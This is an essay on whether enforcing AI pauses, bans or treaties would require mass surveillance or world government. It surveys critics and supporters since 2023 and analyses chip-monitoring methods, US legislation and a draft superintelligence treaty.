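Countries can enforce a worldwide ban without a world government. Existing weapons bans are treaties, and each country polices its own people. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Hughes complains that most countries do not bring their own rules into line with such agreements, so he wants agencies with their own powers.

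Enforcing a ban nationally preserves the outside examples that Caplan thinks are important. If one country used the ban as an excuse for tyranny, its people and officials could still see other countries enforcing the same ban while keeping their courts and elections. On Caplan's numbers, this would matter far more than any safeguard inside a single world agency.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried that it might later decay into totalitarianism, with no free country left outside it. He also thinks treaties can gradually lead to world government. An environmental treaty with real power over holdouts would end up controlling much of its members' economic policy, and he points out that the European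 Union grew out of a trading bloc.

The weapons agencies have not developed toward totalitarian rule. The IAEA is nearly 70 years old and cannot get into an enrichment plant at Isfahan. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. So far governments have kept such bodies too weak, but no such body has had to enforce a leakproof ban on something that small groups could make.

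National enforcement has its own dangers for freedom. An autocrat can cite the treaty to justify watching dissidents, and richer members may pay for the equipment. A treaty could not stop an autocrat from monitoring more than it requires, but it could reduce the risk by specifying what members must monitor, such as the sale of certain machines, and by giving them no credit for watching people in general.

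Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers, by letting international inspectors look for anthrax, or over their lives. Wright had in mind inspectors who would search a particular freezer only if evidence pointed to it. That is an ordinary search, which national police with a warrant could carry out under a treaty.

A ban meant only to delay a technology can still work if a few countries enforce it badly, but if the ban has to be leakproof, one such country could undo the work of all the others. The others would have to accept the risk, attack that country, or create an authority that could overrule it. Creating that authority would be a step towards the world government that Caplan fears.

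## The charge against AI pauses and treaties since 2023

For two decades the dispute over relinquishment was mostly about machines that nobody had built. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its competitors hurried to train larger models. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

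The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the main developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter also called for lasting oversight, including the tracking of large pools of computing power, but allowed other AI research to continue. Only a handful of companies could train such models in 2023, so inspectors could have checked this pause without monitoring private citizens.

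A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *TIME* magazine, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called Joy's remedies unworkable, but his own proposal was more drastic. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the type of chip used to train AI, and to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary, even in a country outside the agreement. He thought preventing extinction by AI was worth some risk of nuclear war.

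He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, which governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. The falling ceiling matters more to the surveillance charge than the airstrikes do, because by proposing it he admitted that the banned work will keep getting easier, so enforcement will have to cover smaller and smaller computers.

### Policing every computer

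The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen restated the charge almost in full in June 2023. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that plutonium is hard to obtain, but AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn to build from free courses and published software. He said that stopping its spread would require totalitarian oppression, with a world government controlling all computers and its agents seizing chips, and would leave no society worth protecting. He considered the fear behind such proposals a moral panic. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he divided those spreading it into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of the hysteria.

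Joy had used the same contrast with nuclear materials to argue for relinquishment. It fits finished AI models, which are files that people can copy, much better than it fits the making of a leading model, which takes thousands of scarce chips. Andreessen was arguing against attempts to keep AI in general out of the wrong hands, which would indeed mean policing ordinary computers, but the signers of the March letter had asked for much less.

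In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that even a limit on the largest models would reach ordinary computers. He was criticising a plan to license powerful models. Many people connected to OpenAI and Google had helped to write the plan. Howard argued that developers could evade any limit on data centres by joining home computers over the internet. Video gamers own the same kind of chip that data centres use for AI, and he said that the world had more computing capacity for games than for AI. Volunteers had already pooled their machines for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. One entrepreneur was designing a training machine that would draw only as much power as an electric car charger, so that it would not arouse suspicion. Howard concluded that the safety the planners promised would require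 bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers".

Howard quoted Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who had studied how to monitor AI chips. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing citizens' use of their personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit saw this as a reason to monitor only the specialised chips in data centres. Howard replied that monitoring would fail unless it covered personal computers too.

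Who is right depends on whether pooled home computers can do the work of a data centre. The chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. By 2025 researchers had trained useful models over the internet, but these were far smaller than the leading ones. Howard's argument was therefore a forecast, as Postrel's had been. It also assumes that a rule has to stop everyone. A limit on data centres would still have delayed a dangerous model if gamers could train one only years after the big companies could have.

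### A pause that gets harder to enforce

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often work on AI risk, held a debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. The critics of a pause among them were harder for its advocates to dismiss than Andreessen, because they did not think the danger was a moral panic.

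Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, gave the most careful version of the surveillance charge since 2000. He was unsure about a brief pause but opposed an indefinite restriction that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, which he thought had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of happening. He thought a temporary pause could easily turn into one. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a permanent phase-out. No company could strictly prove that a new AI system was safe, either, so a pause that lasted until one did might never end.

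Barnett argued that enforcing a ban would require surveillance because the cost of training AI would keep falling. He estimated that training an AI with human abilities might eventually take as few as 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips 11 times as expensive, hardware progress at that rate would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed. In computer vision, by one estimate, they halved it about every nine months.

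These rates show which part of a ban would matter most. Suppose a dangerous system costs $100 million to train today, and hobbyists could afford to train it at $10,000. With hardware costs halving every two and a half years and algorithms halving the computing required every nine months, the price would fall that far after the following times:

| What governments manage to stop | Years until the $100 million system costs $10,000 |
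|---|---|
| Neither better chips nor better algorithms | About 8 |
| Better chips only | About 10 |
| Better algorithms only | About 33 |
| Both | Never |

Stopping progress in algorithms gains about 25 years, compared with only about two for chips, but people can improve algorithms with small experiments and publish the results as ordinary research. Barnett concluded that a lasting pause would need global monitoring on an unprecedented scale and police who suppressed what people now regard as free speech.

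The table is probably too pessimistic about bans. Chips and algorithms improve quickly partly because companies spend heavily on them, and a ban would remove much of the reason to spend. Barnett also based his rate of algorithmic progress on one branch of AI. But even if progress were three times slower, hobbyists could get round a limit only on large training runs after about 23 years. A six-month pause would be too short for this to matter.

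Barnett also argued that a pause could lead to tyranny through relations between countries. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, though most would gain from doing so, because any country that refuses to cooperate attracts money. Barnett thought the rewards for defecting from an AI pause would be much greater, so only a world government could maintain one, possibly after a war. To illustrate how such a government might police the pause, he quoted Bostrom's description of the freedom tag.

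Barnett said he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He agreed with Yudkowsky that tyranny could be the lesser evil, and disagreed with him mainly about the size of the danger. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state.

Some participants replied that people would sooner abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule. If so, Barnett's argument was a reason to expect a pause to end before it led to tyranny. Barnett answered that totalitarian rule was not far-fetched, since about a quarter of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies. That shows that totalitarian government is possible, but not that a democracy would adopt it to save a failing ban. More's prediction in 2000 that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail also depended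 on assuming that a democracy would do this.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who also took part, made two objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and thought either was enough. She said that governments were unlikely to establish a global pause that achieved its aims, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". She did not argue for the second claim at length and referred readers to Barnett.

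Belrose spends most of her essay arguing that a pause would backfire. She expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work for them remotely, while illegal laboratories rented computers abroad. She also expected chips to improve 16-fold in ten years, so ending the pause could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in what AI could do. This argument, like Reynolds and Kopel's about nanotechnology, gives supporters of a ban a reason to want stricter enforcement.

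### Monopoly and world government

Several critics worried less about surveillance than about who would end up in charge. Howard spent most of his essay on this concern, which would apply even if no one spied on private citizens. He argued that a licensing system would give a few companies full use of the most powerful models and everyone else only a restricted service. Those companies could shape what people believed and use their models to build better ones, until they became more powerful than any state.

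This is a serious objection to licensing but a weaker one to the moratorium that Yudkowsky wanted, because no company can have a monopoly on models that nobody may train. The inspectors would still have considerable power, though.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. They thought it would be hard to enforce as more people learned to build such systems, and that it would make society brittle because everything would depend on a few companies keeping control. They preferred to make society more resilient to misuse. Their argument supports two premises of the surveillance charge, that many people could do the work and that there are better ways to meet the danger, but it does not depend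 on the claim that enforcement leads to a police state.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

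Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI policy, objected that the condition would itself concentrate power. Ball debated Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Shapira. He argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". Ball also doubted that a law could define superintelligence without banning much that was useful.

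Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball said he would have remained silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Ball was troubled by the provision for waiting until safety was proven. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed that the people who wrote the statement had added that clause to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent, because only a conditional ban needs an approved laboratory.

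Tegmark replied that AI needed only the kind of safety standards that governments already apply to medicines. A company would have to show independent experts that its system's benefits outweighed its harms, so the law would not have to define superintelligence. Ball feared that a regulator of such a general technology would acquire power over almost everything, and that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to block competition.

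Tegmark's model covers how a government could judge companies that ask for approval, but not how it would find those that don't. Drug companies submit to regulators because they want to sell to the public, whereas a secret superintelligence project might never sell anything. The surveillance charge depends on this point, but Ball did not press it because he was mainly worried about the regulator's power.

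The investor Peter Thiel warns of a world state. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments. D'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes him telling a *New York Times* columnist in 2025 that people who discuss existential risks should also consider "the one-world totalitarian state", because world government is the default solution people propose. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*, he puts this in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon.

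Thiel's argument resembles Caplan's warning that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade countries to unite. It is about what frightened people will agree to, so it would apply even if inspectors could enforce an AI treaty without watching anyone at home. According to The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the columnist, Ross Douthat, replied that such a tyrant might well use the tools that Thiel was building. This reply weakens Thiel's case against treaties in particular, though it doesn't refute him. If companies sell surveillance systems to governments anyway, rejecting a ban on AI will not stop a tyrant from using them.

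Only some of these critics, then, make the surveillance charge in full:

| Critic | Target | Feared route to tyranny | Does it depend on mass surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Stopping the spread of AI | Governments control every computer | Yes |
| Howard | Licensing powerful models | A few companies dominate everyone else | Partly |
| Barnett | A long pause with no fixed end | Cheaper training requires ever wider policing | Yes |
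| Belrose | A global pause | Worldwide institutions become permanent | Only through Barnett's argument |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Keeping AI in few hands | None is central to their case | No |
| Ball | A ban until AI is proved safe | An approved group gains a monopoly | No |
| Thiel | Treaties and moratoriums | Frightened people accept a world state | No |

### Force, delay and the eight-chip limit

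Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes attracted much of the criticism. He defended it in an addendum to the article, saying that politics rests on force. In his view, people who pass a law must accept that police will jail those who defy it and may shoot those who try to escape, just as people who want an effective treaty must accept that it may lead to sanctions or war. He cited George Orwell's view that totalitarian governments use vague language to hide violence, and argued that it was more honest to say openly what force a policy may require.

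This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ban is tyrannical simply because governments would enforce it, since democracies jail people every day. But it leaves out how much the authorities must learn about everyone else before they know whom to jail. Murder and drug laws both rest on force, but drug laws have led American police to search and wiretap many more people.

Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the same passage. One objected that attacking a country that had never signed a treaty was not treaty enforcement. Another expected governments to try diplomacy and economic sanctions first, and thought small countries would probably give in. A third pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone replied that neither target had nuclear weapons. These comments all concern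 the risk of war, which is a separate issue from freedom at home.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered part of the charge in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), before most recent critics made it. She complained that people treated coordination as if it meant a miraculous world government. She pointed out that societies already hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning and some medical research, and that companies, funders and researchers could slow AI through many separate decisions. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later forum post, distinguished slowing AI, which a country can do alone through ordinary regulation, from a long-term moratorium.

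Grace's answer is enough for people who only want a delay, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky, who believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone.

He and his colleague Nate Soares argued for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They proposed making it illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. Eight such chips fit in a single server, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2024. Few people have one at home, but many companies and universities own them, so inspectors would have far more places to visit than under the 2023 letter.

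The limit on publishing would affect anyone with a computer and a good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept part of what Barnett said a lasting ban would require, just as Joy came to accept limits on free speech. They do not have to accept the rest, because a rule for journals and websites does not require a government to read everyone's mail. Researchers could still share papers privately, however.

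Supporters of a ban usually answer the surveillance charge by pointing to the size of the AI industry. The online magazine Persuasion hosted an exchange about a moratorium proposal, which had said that governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, needs a large industrial process. A reader called this "completely naive and dangerous", arguing that superintelligence might need no more than today's data centres and that the hardware would keep shrinking. Monitoring could be feasible at first but not later, which was Joy's reason for acting early.

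Another supporter, replying to a post against licensing in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued that free countries already accept surveillance on the necessary scale. The reader wrote that governments already cooperate closely against drugs and routinely watch financial transactions of $10,000. American banks do file about 20 million reports on large cash transactions each year, and the United States has not become totalitarian, so a democracy can live with a good deal of routine monitoring. The results are less encouraging, because money laundering and the drug trade continue.

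### Tyranny without a ban

The critics compare a ban with a free society that carries on as before. Some supporters of restrictions reply that advanced AI could destroy that society even if nothing is banned. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation is now needed to seize power, so that a small group could do it alone.

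The danger became more concrete in early 2026, when the US Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dwarkesh Patel explains in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel calls the episode a warning shot. He expects that within 20 years AI systems will make up 99 per cent of the workforce, including soldiers and police.

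If this is right, the surveillance charge is much weaker, because liberty is at risk either way. Monitoring chip sales would give a government far less power over its citizens than an army of obedient machines would. But this does not settle the case for a ban, because a government might stop companies from building advanced AI while secretly building it for its own police, which would be worse for freedom than either policy on its own. Yudkowsky's rule that governments and armies get no exceptions is meant to prevent this, and it is probably the hardest part of his proposal to enforce.

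The length of a ban also matters. Suppose a ban has a 2 per cent chance of producing a lasting tyranny, and advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance whenever it arrives. A permanent ban that holds would lower the total risk from 5 to 2 per cent, but a ban that only delays AI would raise it to nearly 7, unless people use the delay to limit what governments may do with the technology. A supporter of a temporary pause who uses this reply therefore also needs a plan for those limits.

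By 2026 each side was accusing the other of concentrating power. In March the Future of Life Institute published a declaration warning that the race to deploy AI could concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, and calling for AI that protects liberty. Its 2025 statement against superintelligence had by then gathered more than 134,000 signatures. PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, wanted an indefinite international pause until developers could guarantee safety and there was democratic control, according to the Longterm Wiki. In a May interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, discussed a treaty and the power superintelligence would give whoever controlled it.

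Thiel had become the most prominent critic to connect AI treaties with tyranny. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay that Thiel published that July with Sam Wolfe. Thiel and Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses fears about AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. On this view, campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg unknowingly help him by promoting treaties and moratoriums. Lichtenberg observes that the description fits everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, and that calling regulators servants of the Antichrist leaves no way to discuss a particular regulation on its merits. Ball had meanwhile gone to work for OpenAI, as Buteau notes in *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*.

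### Compared with 2000

Much of the argument is the same as in 2000. Andreessen describes a government policing every computer, much as Postrel described one watching every garage. Belrose, like More, held that a ban would fail and that enforcing it would threaten freedom. The critics still tend to describe what a perfect ban would need and quickly conclude that any ban would need the same.

The proposals are more specific now. Joy never said what he wanted to give up, so his critics had to guess how anyone would enforce it. Yudkowsky specified which chips to track and which buildings to bomb, so his critics could examine those measures. AI also has a chokepoint that Joy's technologies lacked, because leading models depend on chips that very few companies can make. This weakens the claim that anyone can develop the technology. The critics' main new argument is Barnett's reply that the chokepoint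 will matter less each year. Joy had conceded that the barriers would disappear over time, but nobody in 2000 estimated how fast.

Attitudes to business have also changed. Postrel and Kurzweil trusted competition to produce defences. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a few AI companies will become too powerful, and they oppose some restrictions because these might benefit the largest companies.

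Hardly anyone in the new debate refers to the old one. Neither Barnett nor Belrose mentions Joy. Barnett took his example of a police state from Bostrom. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world also came up in Thiel's Hoover interview, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now*. The signers of the 2023 letter cited human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make germs more dangerous) as earlier cases of restraint. They did not mention Joy's proposal, which had not led to any restraint.

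A few people took part in both debates. Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether a ban was worth attempting, while More remained opposed. Kurzweil said in 2023 that he had not signed the letter because its criterion was too vague, those who paused might fall behind those who did not, and narrower measures could address the dangers without delaying medicine. That is still his case for fine-grained relinquishment. In that statement, he did not repeat his earlier claim that only a totalitarian system could stop the technology.

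## What monitoring AI chips and training would involve

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, wired together so closely that they act as one machine, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Most computers are useless for this. As long as that remains true, governments can limit training by monitoring a small industry. Howard and Barnett expected this to change, and thought governments would then have to monitor everyone's computers.

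### Why chips are easier to watch than code

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues explained why a government might regulate AI through hardware. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold from particular buyers. Officials can also often see the buildings that house large numbers of chips, and very few companies can make the best ones.

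The supply of AI chips depended on very few companies in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories could run the process that most AI chips used. Those factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominated the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China was building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

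Monitoring chip production in Taiwan would be awkward because China claims the island and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Sites with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips are easy to spot from their size and power use, and intelligence services could probably detect sites with about 10,000. Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be detected, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hundred H100s fit in 13 servers, which would fill a few cabinets in an office building.

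Supervising the factories would not account for chips that companies have already bought. New chips will soon outnumber these, but a secret project could still use the old ones if it gathered enough of them, even if they were a small share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to trace the old chips too, through sales records, power consumption, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations of suspected smuggling.

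### What each tool reveals, and about whom

Most of the proposed tools collect information about companies that own or rent many chips. Interviews and tips are the main exception.

| Tool | What it reveals | Whose affairs it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where they should be | Owners of large clusters |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents a lot of computing power | Large customers, and small ones if the threshold is low |
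| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's owner |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are probably training a model | The data centre's operator |
| On-chip records | Which model the chips were training | The operator and its customers |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | The operator and its staff |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Researchers and their colleagues |

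A chip registry would work much like car registration. If factories have shipped a million chips and owners have registered 950,000, inspectors know that 50,000 are missing, but not where they are.

A laboratory that cannot buy chips can rent them, so cloud companies would have to know their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with dangerous potential. How far this intrudes on the public depends on how many chips someone can rent without being checked. Very few people rent 1,000 chips, but checking everyone who rents even one would include students doing coursework. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting small-scale computing.

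*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) groups checks on exported chips by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it or what it is used for. It rates video walkthroughs of a data centre, which an auditor directs remotely, as relatively invasive, and fixed video inspection as invasive mainly during setup. The paper also proposes using export checks as a trial for a future treaty, since inspectors could find out which methods work before much depends on them.

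Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server sends a coded message to a chip, and the chip sends back an answer that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, as its owner declared, but not in mainland China. An owner can delay an answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone finds a way to answer in the chip's place.

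*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with the alternatives. It concludes that the method is the best option when physical inspections follow up the leads, and that the cost would be feasible but not trivial. The method would make smuggling more expensive. CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. It recommends that an independent body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

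Location checks help enforce export controls, which restrict where chips go. They are much less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because someone can train a forbidden model on chips that never leave their declared building.

Sensors outside a chip can help show whether it is training a model or running one for customers. During training, the power use of many chips tends to rise and fall together, while the power use of chips serving customers is less regular. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for such differences in the electric current that a chip draws. It cites a set of recordings from Nvidia chips that includes training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. A current sensor doesn't read anyone's data, but its results are only suggestive because different computations can draw similar amounts of power.

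Yonadav Shavit, whom Howard quoted against limits on computing, designed a more direct method in 2023. Software on each chip would occasionally save a record of whatever model was in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to repeat parts of it. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which declared run had produced each record. A record that matched no declared run would suggest secret training.

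Sampling works well because a large training run uses so many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly used 1,000 of them for a training run. Inspectors who check 230 chips at random have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the run used 10,000 chips, they need to check only 22 for the same chance. Sampling cannot detect training at a site that inspectors do not know about.

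### Proving a fact without opening the files

The inspectors Shavit proposes might see a company's trade secrets or its customers' personal data. Coe and Vaynman found that the risk of such exposure had prevented arms agreements. Several research groups are trying to use cryptography to avoid exposing this information.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A data centre can therefore give inspectors a file's hash today and keep the file itself. If the inspectors ask for the file a year later, they can recalculate the hash and compare it with the original to see whether anyone has altered the file.

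*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious version. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would be used to hash everything that passed through. Inspectors could later demand particular pieces of data, which a secure facility would check for compliance while keeping their contents private. Anyone who secretly trained a model in the building would find it very hard to get it out through those cables unnoticed.

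The two sides would not have to trust the same computer chip, which either might suspect the other of tampering with. The taps would use glass splitters that divide the light in a fibre, and the two sides would jointly generate any random numbers the system needed, so that neither could choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Privacy would still depend on the secure facility, because the real data would go there.

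Another approach uses a protected area inside the chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into. This area could issue a signed statement about a computation, such as how many operations it took, without showing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the H100 has such an area but that it does not work across several chips. Developers train leading models on hundreds or thousands of them. Nvidia has suggested that its next generation of chips would remove this limit. The paper concludes that the method needs more research before governments could rely on it.

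A *zero-knowledge proof* can also show an inspector that a computation followed a rule without revealing anything else about it. Producing one usually takes many times more computing than the original computation, which makes it impractical for a large training run.

No single method is reliable enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines six layers of verification. One is inside the chips, two use separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, a violation would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of escaping all six.

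A secret site would have no monitored chips or sensors, so only the three layers that rely on people would apply. On the same assumptions, they would together miss 12.5 per cent. The better a government hides a project, the more its rivals have to learn from the people who work on it. This falls some way short of watching the public, but it involves individuals more directly than counting chips does.

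### American law in 2026

The United States has concentrated on keeping chips out of China. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

The chip industry opposed the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 a trade association to which Nvidia belongs called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*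 (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also argued in a company blog post that a hidden way into a chip, or a switch to turn it off remotely, would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that its chips had such features. A system that only measures how long a chip takes to reply would not need a remote switch, though customers abroad may find it hard to check that there isn't one.

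Nvidia then adopted some tracking itself. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia announced the requirement in the same week that Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China. Under this arrangement the seller checks its own customers, which CSET wanted to avoid.

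None of this limits what anyone may train. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills on advanced AI would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. A centre in the Commerce Department could also order companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit the inputs to development, which presumably include computing power. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

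The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises due process and civil penalties, and describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The penalties and the emergency power would apply to a few companies, and using them would not require the government to watch private citizens.

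The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, has proposed a way to limit companies without making officials judge the purpose of each experiment. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors inside the company would check these shares, but they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent. If it used that share to make its models more capable, its competitors would get the improvements too.

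### The draft superintelligence treaty

An American law would not bind other countries, so supporters of a worldwide ban have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, who work with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a much more detailed draft. It would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

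The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its rules on training depend on how many arithmetical operations a run uses:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model it released in late 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴.

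Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would mostly affect companies and universities, as would the eight-chip limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and would then update a register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

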